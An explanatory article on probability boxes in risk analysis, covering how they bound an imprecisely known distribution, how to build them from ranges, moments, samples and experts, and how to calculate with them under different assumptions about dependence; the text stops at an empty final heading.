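# Probability boxes: bounding a distribution that is only partly known

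## What a probability box is

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that enclose a probability distribution that is not known exactly. Risk analysts use p-boxes for quantities such as the load on a beam or the concentration of a pollutant, when the evidence rules out many distributions but does not single out one. Much of the method comes from Scott Ferson, a risk analyst who worked for years at the research firm Applied Biomathematics, and his colleagues. They call calculation with p-boxes "probability bounds analysis". It produces bounds on the distribution of a model's result, whereas an ordinary simulation produces a single distribution.

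### Variability and incertitude

Variability is real difference in a quantity across time, place or individuals. The adults of a town differ in height, for example, and measuring them more carefully will not reduce those differences. Incertitude is a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce, such as not knowing the height of one particular adult whom nobody has measured. Engineers usually call variability aleatory uncertainty and incertitude epistemic uncertainty. In *Verified computation with probabilities*, Ferson and Siegrist distinguish incertitude, which depends on who is looking and what they have measured, from variability, which exists whether or not anyone observes it. They acknowledge that the two can be hard to separate in a given case, and that one can turn into the other when the analyst changes scale.

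A probability box (p-box) bounds a cumulative distribution function (CDF) when the analyst does not know which CDF is the right one. The CDF, written F(x), is the standard tool for describing variability. It gives the probability that a quantity is at most x, and it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. A p-box avoids the second distribution used in second-order Monte Carlo simulation, a common method in which the analyst places a probability distribution on the parameters of another distribution and samples from both. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, objected that this method often requires assumptions nobody can justify.

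### The definition and its two readings

Take two functions, F₋ and F₊, that never decrease as x increases, that have values between 0 and 1, and that satisfy F₋(x) ≤ F₊(x) everywhere. The p-box is this pair together with every CDF F that runs between them:

F₋(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F₊(x) for all x.

The upper bound F₊ is the left edge of the box on a graph, because a curve that is higher at every x reaches any given height at a smaller x. The lower bound F₋ is the right edge. The names are easy to mix up, and most software and papers use the terms "left bound" and "right bound".

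*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives an example. A quantity has a uniform distribution, so its probability is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. The analyst knows only that the minimum is in [1, 2] and the maximum is in [5, 6]. Raising either endpoint shifts probability to the right, which lowers the CDF. The left bound is therefore the highest possible CDF, that of the uniform distribution from 1 to 5. The right bound is the lowest possible CDF, that of the uniform distribution from 2 to 6.

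Reading the box vertically gives bounds on a probability. At x = 3 the left bound is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and the right bound is (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25, so the probability of a value of at most 3 lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Reading the box horizontally gives bounds on a quantile, the x-value at a chosen probability level. At the level 0.5 the left bound is at x = 3 and the right bound is at x = 4, so the median lies between 3 and 4. The 95th percentile lies between 4.8 and 5.8. The slant of the box shows variability, and its breadth, here one unit at every level, shows incertitude.

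The two curves leave out some of what the analyst knew. Any uniform distribution that fits the description has a width between 3 and 5, so it puts between 0.2 and 0.33 of its probability on values from 3 to 4. The box allows anything from 0 to 0.5, because it also contains CDFs that are not uniform, such as one that stays at 0.5 from 3 to 4 and one that climbs from 0.25 to 0.75 over the same range. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2016) distinguishes free p-boxes, which admit every CDF between the bounds, from parametric ones, which admit only members of a stated family with parameters in stated intervals. For the same reason, Ferson and Siegrist let a p-box include optional information about the mean, variance and shape.

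Bounds are rigorous if they are sure to enclose the true distribution when the stated information is true. They are best possible, or sharp, if they are rigorous and cannot be tightened without more information. The bounds in the uniform example are both. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) includes sharpness in the definition of a p-box, whereas the Sandia report treats it as a desirable property that only some p-boxes have.

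Probability distributions, intervals and exact numbers are all special cases of probability boxes. With no incertitude, the two bounds coincide and the box is an ordinary CDF. If the analyst knows only that a value lies in an interval, say [2, 4], the left bound jumps from 0 to 1 at 2 and the right bound does so at 4. If the analyst knows the number exactly, both bounds jump from 0 to 1 at that number.

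### A range and nothing else

Suppose we know only that a quantity lies between 1 and 6. The p-box is then a rectangle, because the probability that the value is at most 3, or at most any other number inside the range, can be anything from 0 to 1.

Statistical convention would give a much more definite answer by applying Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which selects the uniform distribution from 1 to 6. Under that distribution, a value of at most 3 has probability 0.4. The argument is that any other distribution would express extra information about which values are likelier, and the analyst is assumed to have none. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya reply in *Whereof one cannot speak* that the uniform distribution expresses extra information too. Someone who does not know the probabilities has no grounds for calling them equal. The uniform is one of infinitely many distributions that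 fit between the two endpoints, and no evidence favours it.

A square plot whose side is between 1 and 6 metres illustrates the objection. Its area is between 1 and 36 square metres, and the same principle, applied to the area, gives a probability of 8/35, or about 0.23, that the area is at most 9 square metres. But the area is at most 9 exactly when the side is at most 3, which had probability 0.4 when the principle was applied to the side. The rectangle avoids this inconsistency because it uses only the range, and the range of the side converts directly into the range of the area.

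Trained people disagree about this. Ferson and Siegrist describe a question put to Riskanal, a mailing list for risk analysts. If A is some value or values between 2 and 4, and B lies between 3 and 5, what can one say about A + B? Half of those who answered treated both as uniform and independent, and got a triangular distribution from 5 to 9 with its peak at 7 and more than two thirds of its probability between 6.1 and 7.9. The other half added the endpoints and answered [5, 9]. Ferson and Siegrist think the interval is the right answer, at least in risk analysis, because nothing in the question makes 5 less likely than 7. They report that this view provokes "agitated criticism from probabilists", and they grant that incertitude is sometimes small enough to ignore.

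The choice between a uniform distribution and an interval also depends on the purpose of the calculation. Beer, Ferson and Kreinovich (2012), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Engineering Analyses*, consider a floor beam with a strict limit on how far it may bend and a load for which the engineer has only bounds. The engineer needs the largest possible deflection, which interval analysis gives directly, whereas a uniform distribution on the load leads to an average over deflections. However, bounds alone give a rectangular probability box, in which the probability of crossing any threshold within the range could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

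### Dempster-Shafer structures

A p-box represents imprecision in the probabilities, while a Dempster-Shafer structure, based on work by the statisticians Arthur Dempster (1967) and Glenn Shafer (1976), represents it in the values. The structure is a list of sets, called focal elements, each with a share of the total probability, called its mass. The masses add up to 1. In work on p-boxes, the focal elements are closed intervals. They may overlap, unlike the points of an ordinary discrete distribution.

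If half the members of a population gave a blurred measurement of "somewhere from 1 to 3" and the other half "somewhere from 2 to 4", the structure is {([1, 3], 0.5), ([2, 4], 0.5)}. The belief in an event is the total mass of the focal elements that lie wholly inside it, and the plausibility is the total mass of those that overlap or touch it. For the event that the value is at most 3, the belief is 0.5 because only [1, 3] lies inside the event, and the plausibility is 1 because both intervals overlap it. Belief is thus the lowest probability the event can have given the structure, and plausibility is the highest.

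In the p-box derived from the structure, the left bound at x is the plausibility of a value of at most x, which is the total mass of the focal elements whose lower endpoint is x or less. The right bound at x is the belief in a value of at most x, which is the total mass of those whose upper endpoint is x or less. In the example, the left bound rises by 0.5 at 1 and again at 2, and the right bound rises by 0.5 at 3 and again at 4.

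To convert in the opposite direction, the analyst cuts the p-box into horizontal slices. Each slice becomes a focal element that runs from the left bound at the bottom of the slice to the right bound at its top, with a mass equal to the slice's height. Four equal slices of the uniform example yield [1, 3], [2, 4], [3, 5] and [4, 6], each with mass 0.25. The conversion is exact if the bounds are step functions and the cuts pass through every corner. With smooth bounds it is approximate, and the resulting box is wider than the original. For example, converting the four slices back to a p-box gives a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 for a value of at most 3, while the original box gave 0.25 to 0.5. The Sandia report uses 100 slices as its standard, from [1, 2.04] and [1.04, 2.08] up to [4.96, 6], which reduces the upper probability to 0.51.

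Different structures can have the same p-box. The structure {([1, 4], 0.5), ([2, 3], 0.5)} has the same lower and upper endpoints, with the same masses, as the blurred measurements above, so it has the same p-box. But it also implies that at least half the probability lies between 2 and 3, which the blurred measurements do not.

| Event | {([1, 3], 0.5), ([2, 4], 0.5)} | {([1, 4], 0.5), ([2, 3], 0.5)} | Their common p-box |
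|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| At most 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Slicing the p-box that both structures share returns the first structure, so converting the second to a p-box and back permanently loses that fact. The conversion loses more when focal elements have gaps. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a value known to lie either between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1, which has the same p-box as a value known only to lie between 0 and 1.

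How much this matters depends on the question. The Sandia report conjectured, without proof, that the two objects are essentially equivalent for risk analysis. That is reasonable for the chance of exceeding a limit, and Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, likewise find p-boxes sufficient for a final result when the analyst only needs to check a threshold. The last row of the table is a counterexample for the chance of landing within a band. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, work with structures whose masses are intervals, and their conversion to a p-box widens the set of distributions.

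### Lower and upper probability

A p-box gives an event a lower and an upper probability. The statistician Peter Walley explained such numbers through betting on a ticket that pays 1 unit of utility if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. A person's lower probability for the event is the highest price at which they would buy the ticket. The upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of the opposite event. This equals the lowest price at which the same person would sell the ticket, because selling a ticket on an event for 0.5 is the same transaction as buying one against it for 0.5.

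Someone who knows only the p-box in the uniform example would pay up to 0.25 for a ticket that pays 1 if the value is at most 3, and would sell the same ticket for 0.5 or more. At 0.4, they would neither buy nor sell. Someone with a single distribution would have the same buying and selling price, and so would trade at almost any price. On Walley's account, a gap between the two prices is not irrational.

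This account also does not require that a true distribution exist, which helps with processes whose distribution drifts over time. Engineers more often assume that one true CDF exists and lies within the box. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) shows that this second interpretation is always available for a p-box, so the calculations are the same under either one.

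The set of all distributions compatible with the available information is called a credal set. A p-box is a credal set defined only by bounds on the probability that a quantity is at most x, for every x. Any other credal set for a single quantity can be enclosed in a p-box by taking the smallest and largest values of that probability over the set, for every x. Destercke and colleagues point out that this is the tightest p-box that contains the set, but it usually contains other distributions too.

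Even a full table of lower and upper probabilities can lose information contained in the judgements behind it. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of someone who judges that a home win in football is no more probable than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The resulting bounds are 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. Under the original judgements, a bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw cannot have a negative expected value. Under the bounds alone, its expected value can be as low as −1/6, because they allow a draw to be more probable than a win. A p-box gives bounds for even fewer events, but it is easier to compute with.

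### Where the idea came from

Some writers trace the bounding of probabilities back to George Boole's work of 1854, but a modern theory took shape much later. Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, worked out what interval-valued probabilities could mean for repeated experiments, including ones whose relative frequencies never converge. Williamson and Downs (1990), in *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, gave numerical methods for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing quantities when only bounds on their CDFs are available.

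Ferson and Ginzburg brought the argument into risk analysis in 1996. The 2003 Sandia report called Williamson and Downs's bounds "probability boxes", a name Ferson had introduced shortly before. It also collected the ways of obtaining such bounds from evidence and combining them across sources. Most of the mathematics was older, and several groups had developed it independently. *Equivalence of methods for uncertainty propagation of real-valued random variables* (Regan, Ferson and Berleant, 2003) compared four methods built for different purposes, including Williamson and Downs's method and the one based on Dempster-Shafer structures. All four gave the same results for positive quantities described by CDFs when the focal elements were closed intervals.

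## Building a p-box from what is known

The 2003 Sandia report by Ferson and colleagues describes five ways to build a p-box. An analyst can assume a distribution family and bound its parameters, use a model to calculate the quantity from others, update a whole class of prior distributions with data, derive bounds from summary facts such as a mean, or work from measurements. Ferson and colleagues consider summary facts and measurements the most objective starting points. An analyst who uses a model must still build p-boxes for its inputs.

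Summary facts about a distribution give rigorous bounds, which are often the best possible. A sample gives only statistical bounds, which enclose the true distribution in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%.

### From a range and a summary fact

Suppose the repair time of a machine has a minimum m, a mean μ and a maximum M. For a time x between m and μ, the left bound is the largest share p of repairs that can take x or less. Those repairs pull the mean down, and the others must balance them. The pull is weakest if the short repairs all take exactly x, and the balance is strongest if the others all take M. At the limit, px + (1 − p)M = μ, which gives

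p = (M − μ)/(M − x).

From μ upwards the left bound is 1, because every repair could take exactly μ. The right bound is 0 below μ for the same reason. For x between μ and M, the right bound follows from the largest share q of repairs that can take longer than x. That share is largest if the long repairs take barely more than x and the others take m, so qx + (1 − q)m = μ. The right bound is therefore

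1 − q = (x − μ)/(x − m),

and it jumps to 1 at M. These bounds are rigorous and best possible. Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, applies the same formulas to the parameters of medical decision models.

Let the minimum be 0 days, the mean 10 and the maximum 50. If only the range is known, the chance that a repair takes more than 30 days could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Knowing the mean narrows this to between 0 and 10/30, or 1/3. The upper bound corresponds to a third of repairs taking just over 30 days and the rest taking no time. If the mean is uncertain, say between 8 and 12 days, the analyst uses the less favourable value, 12, and the upper bound becomes 12/30, or 0.4.

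The maximum must be the longest repair possible, but analysts often use the longest on record instead. Suppose 50 days is only the record and a repair could take 200. The chance of exceeding 30 days is still at most 1/3, because M does not appear in the right bound. But the chance of exceeding 50 days can now be as high as 10/50, or 0.2, where the first box put it at 0. Using the record as the maximum can therefore understate the risk in the tail, where risk analysts usually need the answer.

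Many CDFs inside the box do not have a mean of 10 days. Treated as distributions, the left edge has a mean of about 1 day and the right edge has a mean of about 26. The bounds are still best possible, because some distribution with the correct mean comes arbitrarily close to each point on each edge. However, different points require different distributions, and no distribution with the correct mean follows a whole edge. An analyst who keeps only the two curves and later needs the mean will get a range of about 1 to 26 days instead of 10.

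A median of 10 days fixes the CDF at one point, with half the probability between 0 and 10 days and half between 10 and 50. The chance of exceeding 30 days is then at most 0.5, which is weaker than the bound from the mean, but the median bounds the probability of short repairs more tightly. A mode of 10 days helps only if the distribution has a single peak, so that its density rises up to 10 and falls afterwards. The left edge is then the uniform distribution from 0 to 10, and the right edge is the uniform distribution from 10 to 50.

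Knowing the standard deviation tightens the bound further. If it is 5 days, Iskandar's formula for a known range, mean and standard deviation limits the chance of exceeding 30 days to 5²/(5² + 20²), or about 0.06. The table gives the largest chance that each set of facts allows. The smallest chance is 0 in every case.

| Facts, in days | 5 days or less | More than 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Range 0 to 50 | 1 | 1 |
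| Range and median 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Range and single mode 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Range and mean 10 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Range, mean 10, standard deviation 5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Range, mean 10, single mode 10 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The last row is tighter than the boxes for the mean and the mode would suggest. An analyst who knows both facts can build both boxes and keep only the region they share, which limits the chance of exceeding 30 days to 1/3. This bound is rigorous but not best possible. The mean alone allows a third of the repairs to cluster just above 30 days, but a distribution with a single peak at 10 cannot have such a cluster. Both facts together allow at most 0.1, which occurs when 80% of the probability is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and 20% evenly from 10 to 50. Ferson and colleagues warn in *Whereof one cannot speak* that intersecting boxes can miss such interactions between constraints.

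Knowing the shape can help even without a mode. If longer repairs are always rarer than shorter ones, the density only falls, and an inequality that the Sandia report takes from Barlow and Marshall (1964) halves the bound based on the mean, from 1/3 to 1/6. An analyst can also set upper and lower limits on the density and integrate each to get bounds on the CDF.

### From a known family with uncertain parameters

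Sometimes the mechanism behind a quantity suggests a distribution family. The sum of many small independent errors is close to normal, their product is close to lognormal, and a component that fails only through random accidents has an exponential lifetime. The analyst then needs bounds only on the parameters.

The Sandia report gives the example of a normal distribution with a mean in [5.6, 6] and a standard deviation in [1, 1.5]. The lower mean always gives the higher CDF, so it forms the left edge. A larger standard deviation raises the CDF below the mean and lowers it above the mean, because it puts more probability in both tails. Each edge therefore joins parts of two normal CDFs.

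| Edge | Below the mean | Above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Left | mean 5.6, standard deviation 1.5 | mean 5.6, standard deviation 1 |
| Right | mean 6, standard deviation 1 | mean 6, standard deviation 1.5 |

The chance of exceeding 8 ranges from about 0.8% on the left edge, where 8 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, to about 9% on the right edge, where it is 1.33 standard deviations above. An analyst who used the midpoints, 5.8 and 1.25, would report 4% without indicating that the true figure could be twice as high or a fifth as large.

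These bounds are rigorous and best possible if the family is right and the parameter intervals are sure to contain the true values. Ferson and colleagues consider assuming a family the easiest route and the hardest to defend. They say the central limit theorem, which underlies the normal and lognormal cases, is widely abused. The theorem justifies treating a sum as normal only if its parts are roughly independent and none dominates. If the parameter intervals are confidence intervals, the box is only statistical, and according to the Sandia report, nobody had worked out exactly what such a box means.

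### From a sample

An analyst who has measurements but does not know the distribution's family can put a Kolmogorov-Smirnov band around the empirical distribution function, a staircase that rises by 1/n at each of n measured values. The band extends a fixed distance above and below the staircase, cut off at 0 and 1. The distance depends only on the sample size and the confidence level. The method assumes that the values are independent random draws from one continuous distribution, but assumes nothing about its shape.

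Ferson and colleagues illustrate it with six values of a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1: 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8. The exact formula gives a half-width of 0.519 for six values at 95% confidence. The bounds are as follows.

| Value x | Empirical share at most x | Right bound | Left bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.85 |
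| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |

Six points constrain the distribution very little. The left bound is already above 0.5 at x = 0, and the right bound is still below 0.5 just short of x = 1, so the median could be anywhere in the possible range. The mean could be anything from about 0.21 to 0.88. The chance of exceeding 0.8 could be as high as 0.52, although none of the measured values exceeded 0.8. For large samples the half-width is about 1.36/√n, so a half-width of 0.1 requires about 185 values.

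Outside the data, the band depends entirely on the limits the analyst supplies. If the analyst used the observed range, 0.2 to 0.8, instead of the possible range, 0 to 1, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding 0.8 would fall from 0.52 to 0. In another Sandia report example, which has 15 imprecise measurements, the upper bound on the mean is about 30 if the largest value seen is also the largest possible. Each unit added to the assumed maximum raises that bound by about a third of a unit. If no physical limit exists, the bound is infinite.

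### When the measurements are intervals

Many instruments report a range instead of a point. In chemistry, a "non-detect" means that a concentration is somewhere between zero and the detection limit. Analysts often enter half the limit, which hides the incertitude. To build a p-box, the analyst instead keeps the whole interval and treats the measurements as a Dempster-Shafer structure with equal masses. The resulting box is rigorous and best possible for the items measured, provided the intervals contain the true values. The errors need not be independent, so the box is valid even if the instrument is miscalibrated, as long as its intervals are wide enough. A record such as "still working after 100 hours" has no upper endpoint, so the box is not finite unless the analyst can supply that endpoint.

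*Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with nine wide, overlapping intervals between 0.15 and 9.9. Five of the lower endpoints and two of the upper endpoints are at most 5, so the share of the nine values that are at most 5 is between 2/9 and 5/9, or 0.22 and 0.56.

If the nine items are a sample from a larger population, the analyst widens the bounds by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov half-width, about 0.43, on each side, which puts the share between 0 and 0.99. Nearly all of that extra width comes from the small sample, and better instruments would barely reduce it. With 900 measurements in the same proportions, the half-width would be about 0.045 and the range 0.18 to 0.60. Most of the remaining width would come from the instruments, and further sampling would not remove it.

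### Confidence limits are not sure bounds

The standard methods of calculating with p-boxes assume that each input box contains the true distribution. A 95% confidence band may not contain it, and the chance that at least one band misses grows with the number of inputs. Ferson, Balch and colleagues (2013), in *Computing with Confidence*, consider a calculation that combines seven 95% confidence intervals. If the intervals are independent, the chance that all seven contain their true values is 0.95⁷, or just under 70%. Without independence, it could be as low as 65%. Presenting the result as a 95% bound, or as a rigorous one, therefore greatly overstates its reliability.

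The Sandia report left this problem open in 2003, and the later paper offers confidence boxes, or c-boxes, as a solution. A c-box has the form of a p-box but describes a fixed, unknown parameter, and it gives a valid confidence interval at every confidence level. For 2 successes in 10 independent trials with the same unknown success probability, the left edge is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 9, and the right edge is a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 8. The 90% confidence interval runs from the 5th percentile of the left edge, 0.037, to the 95th percentile of the right edge, 0.507.

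The advantage of c-boxes is that combining independent ones by the usual p-box methods yields another valid c-box, as Michael Balch proved in 2012. Ferson and colleagues compare the means of two normal populations with four measurements from each. Subtracting two separate confidence intervals, widened to keep 95% confidence overall, gives a range of 0.37 to 6.67 for the difference. Subtracting the c-boxes gives a narrower range, 1.10 to 5.94, at the same confidence.

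An analyst can also convert a c-box for a parameter into a p-box for the next observation. After 2 successes in 10 trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds lies between 2/11 and 3/11. This interval is far tighter than a Kolmogorov-Smirnov band could give for ten values, but it depends on the binomial model. Using a c-box replaces an assumption of certainty with assumptions about how the data arose, which also need to be justified.

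In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to every combination of a plausible prior distribution and a plausible likelihood function, then encloses the resulting posterior distributions in a p-box. In the Sandia report's example, the priors are normal with means between −1 and 1, and the data indicate a value between 14 and 16. The posterior means lie between 2.7 and 10, outside both ranges. Most of the individual posteriors also have smaller variances than the priors, even though the priors and data conflict. Using a wide class of priors therefore does not by itself protect an analyst when the data are surprising.

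### From expert judgement

When measurements are scarce, the bounds often come from experts, who tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Ferson and colleagues cite psychological studies in which ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time missed it 20 to 45% of the time. Ranges meant to contain the middle half of a distribution sometimes contained only about a quarter of it.

An expert's range is therefore a poor substitute for a minimum and a maximum. Suppose an expert gives 0 to 50 as a 98% range for a quantity that cannot physically exceed 100. Treating 50 as the maximum sets the chance of a higher value to 0. That chance could be as high as 0.02 if the expert's 98% is accurate, and as high as 0.45 if the expert is as overconfident as the worst groups in those studies.

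It is safer to ask the expert separately for the physical limits and why the quantity could not go beyond them, and then for facts the expert has some basis for, such as an interval for the median or the mean. The expert does not have to name a distribution for such an interval to be useful. For example, if the median repair time is between 8 and 15 days, at least half of all repairs take 15 days or less.

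Ferson's group built software called Constructor to collect such statements. *CONSTRUCTOR* (Ferson, Hajagos and colleagues, 2005) describes input pages for bounds on parameters, ranges for percentiles, limits drawn on a graph of the CDF, the shape of the distribution, bounds on the density, the probability that a given interval contains the value, and sample data. Users enter what they know as exact numbers or ranges, and the program combines the entries into a p-box. It can also select a single distribution that fits them, for instance by maximum entropy. The manual states that the program is not designed as an elicitation tool, though it may help with elicitation. The program works out what follows from the entries and cannot correct an expert's overconfidence.

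### Combining several sources

Suppose one source puts a quantity between 1 and 3 and another puts it between 2 and 4. Three common ways of combining these ranges give very different answers about the chance of a value above 3.

| Method | When it applies | Result | Chance of exceeding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Every source is certainly right | [2, 3] | 0 |
| Envelope | At least one source is right, but nobody knows which | [1, 4] | 0 to 1 |
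| Mixture | Each source describes a known share of cases, here half | [1, 3] and [2, 4], each with mass 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

For p-boxes in general, at every x, the intersection takes the lowest left bound and the highest right bound, the envelope takes the highest left bound and the lowest right bound, and the mixture takes a weighted average of the bounds. All three give rigorous results if their conditions hold. These conditions describe different situations, so an analyst cannot choose a method just because it gives a narrower answer.

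The mixture is the easiest to misuse. It suits a material that behaves one way in summer and another in winter, with the lengths of the seasons as weights. It is unsuitable when two experts disagree about a single fixed value, because weighting their opinions equally would turn incertitude into variability, as if one expert were right half the time and the other the rest. The Sandia report recommends the envelope for such cases and says that mixture weights should represent frequencies, never the credibility of a source.

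Intersection is risky because its result looks most precise when the sources are closest to contradicting each other. If the second source had given a range of 2.99 to 5, the intersection would be [2.99, 3], which looks nearly exact only because the two ranges barely overlap. If it had given 3.5 to 5, the intersection would be empty, and at least one source must be wrong. With p-boxes the conflict can be harder to spot because the bounds may cross over only part of the range, but a crossing anywhere means that no distribution satisfies both sources.

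Ferson and colleagues discuss two responses to an empty intersection. The analyst can fall back on the envelope, here [1, 5], which is safe if at least one of the two sources is right, or treat the conflict as evidence of a basic error and claim nothing until someone finds it. The second is better when both sources were supposed to be certain, because the conflict proves that at least one is wrong, and the other may be too. Another weakness of the envelope is that one very wide estimate determines the whole result, however good the others are.

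## Calculating with p-boxes

To calculate with p-boxes, an analyst turns each one into a list of intervals with masses, does interval arithmetic on every combination of intervals, and adds up the masses at the end. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding how much mass each combination gets is harder because it depends on how the inputs are related.

### A sum worked by hand

For two inputs, the procedure has four steps.

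1. Slice each p-box horizontally into focal elements, each with a mass.
2. Combine every slice of one input with every slice of the other by interval arithmetic.
3. Give each combination a joint mass. If the inputs are independent, this is the product of the two slice masses.
4. Convert the resulting intervals and masses back to a p-box, using the lower endpoints for the left bound and the upper endpoints for the right bound.

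The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower endpoints to the sum of their upper endpoints. Subtraction pairs each interval's lower endpoint with the other's upper endpoint, so [a, b] − [c, d] is [a − d, b − c]. A product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four endpoint products, and a quotient works the same way if the divisor's interval does not contain zero.

Suppose A lies in [1, 2] or [3, 4] and B lies in [0, 1] or [2, 4], with mass 0.5 on each interval. The four possible intervals for A + B are [1, 3], [3, 6], [3, 5] and [5, 8].

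| | B in [0, 1] | B in [2, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| A in [1, 2] | [1, 3] | [3, 6] |
| A in [3, 4] | [3, 5] | [5, 8] |

If A and B are independent, each of the four intervals for A + B has mass 0.25. Only [5, 8] extends above 6, and part of it lies below 6, so the chance that A + B exceeds 6 is between 0 and 0.25. The chance that A + B is at most 4 is between 0.25 and 0.75, because [1, 3] lies below 4, [5, 8] lies above 4, and the other two intervals contain 4.

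With 100 slices per input, adding two inputs produces 10,000 intervals, and adding a third would produce a million. The Williamson-Downs algorithm prevents this growth by condensing the result back to 100 intervals after each operation. It sorts the 10,000 lower endpoints and keeps the smallest of each successive hundred, then sorts the upper endpoints and keeps the largest of each hundred. This always rounds outward, so the box becomes slightly too wide but never too narrow.

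Multiplying the masses assumes that knowing which slice A falls in does not change the probabilities for B's slices, but it allows the positions within the slices to be related. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues call this random-set independence in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004). They also describe stricter definitions of independence, such as one that requires every possible joint distribution to be the product of a distribution for A and a distribution for B. These definitions are equivalent for precise distributions but not for p-boxes. Bounds calculated under random-set independence also enclose the results under the stricter definitions, but may be wider than necessary under those definitions.

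### When the dependence is unknown

If nobody knows how A and B are related, the four joint masses can vary, but each row and column of the table must still add up to 0.5. If [5, 8] has mass t, then [1, 3] also has mass t, and [3, 6] and [3, 5] each have mass 0.5 − t, where t can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

The chance of exceeding 6 can now be as high as 0.5, twice the limit under independence. This happens when high values of A always occur with high values of B. The chance that A + B is at most 4 lies between t and 1 − t, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. It reaches those extremes when high values of A always occur with low values of B. Different patterns of dependence therefore produce different parts of the output box, and an analyst who tries only one or two can miss part of it.

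With more slices, a computer can solve the same problem by linear programming. The unknowns are the joint masses, which cannot be negative and must add up to the known mass of each slice. For each threshold z, the computer minimizes the mass on intervals wholly at or below z to get the right bound, and maximizes the mass on intervals that start at or below z to get the left bound. Berleant and Goodman-Strauss described this method in 1998.

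The row and column totals are essential. Ferson and colleagues divide a quantity X, with four slices of mass 1/4, by a quantity Y, with three slices of mass 1/3. Each of the twelve combinations could have a mass of up to 1/4, and six of them include a quotient of zero. Those six come from just two slices of X, so the probability that the quotient is zero is at most 0.5. Using only the separate limits on the six combinations would put that maximum at 1.

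Williamson and Downs's formulas give the same bounds for a sum of two quantities without a linear program. In the notation used earlier for the right bound F₋ and the left bound F₊, they are

right bound at z = the largest value of F₋(x) + G₋(y) − 1, or 0 if that is negative;

left bound at z = the smallest value of F₊(x) + G₊(y), or 1 if that is greater,

where F refers to X, G refers to Y, and the search covers all pairs x and y that add up to z. The right bound follows because X + Y is certain to be at most z if X is at most x and Y is at most y, and the probability that both happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus 1. The left bound follows because X + Y can be at most z only if X is at most x or Y is at most y, and the probability of one or the other is no more than the sum of their probabilities. In the worked example with z = 6, taking x = 4 and y = 2 gives a right bound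 of 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the chance of exceeding 6 is again at most 0.5.

These are Fréchet bounds, which hold for any dependence between the inputs. They can be wide even when both input distributions are known exactly, as in the next table, where X and Y are each uniform from 0 to 1.

| Dependence between X and Y | Chance that X + Y is at most 1 | Chance that X + Y exceeds 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.02 |
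| Perfect: both rise together | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Opposite: one rises as the other falls | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.20 |

Perfect dependence is not the worst case for the upper tail. If the highest fifth of the X values are paired in reverse order with the highest fifth of the Y values, so that 0.8 goes with 1 and 0.9 with 0.9, each of these pairs adds up to 1.8. A fifth of all sums therefore reach 1.8, compared with a tenth under perfect dependence.

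Some analysts simulate perfect dependence as a cautious substitute for full bounds. They draw one random probability level and use it for every quantity that is added or multiplied, and use the opposite level for those that are subtracted or used as divisors. In an example with four inputs, Ferson and colleagues found that this more than doubled the 90th percentile, which was about 6 under independence. They recommend the method only as a rough guide, because other patterns of dependence can make the tail even heavier.

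For three or more inputs, applying the formulas two at a time gives rigorous bounds, but they may not be the tightest possible. For three uniform quantities from 0 to 1, the formulas give an upper bound of 0.3 on the probability that the total exceeds 2.7, while the true limit is 0.2. If the total exceeded 2.7 in a share p of cases, each quantity would average at most 1 − p/2 over those cases, so the total would average at most 3 − 1.5p, which is below 2.7 when p is more than 0.2. A single linear program over all three inputs avoids this slack but takes much more computation.

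### When the dependence is partly known

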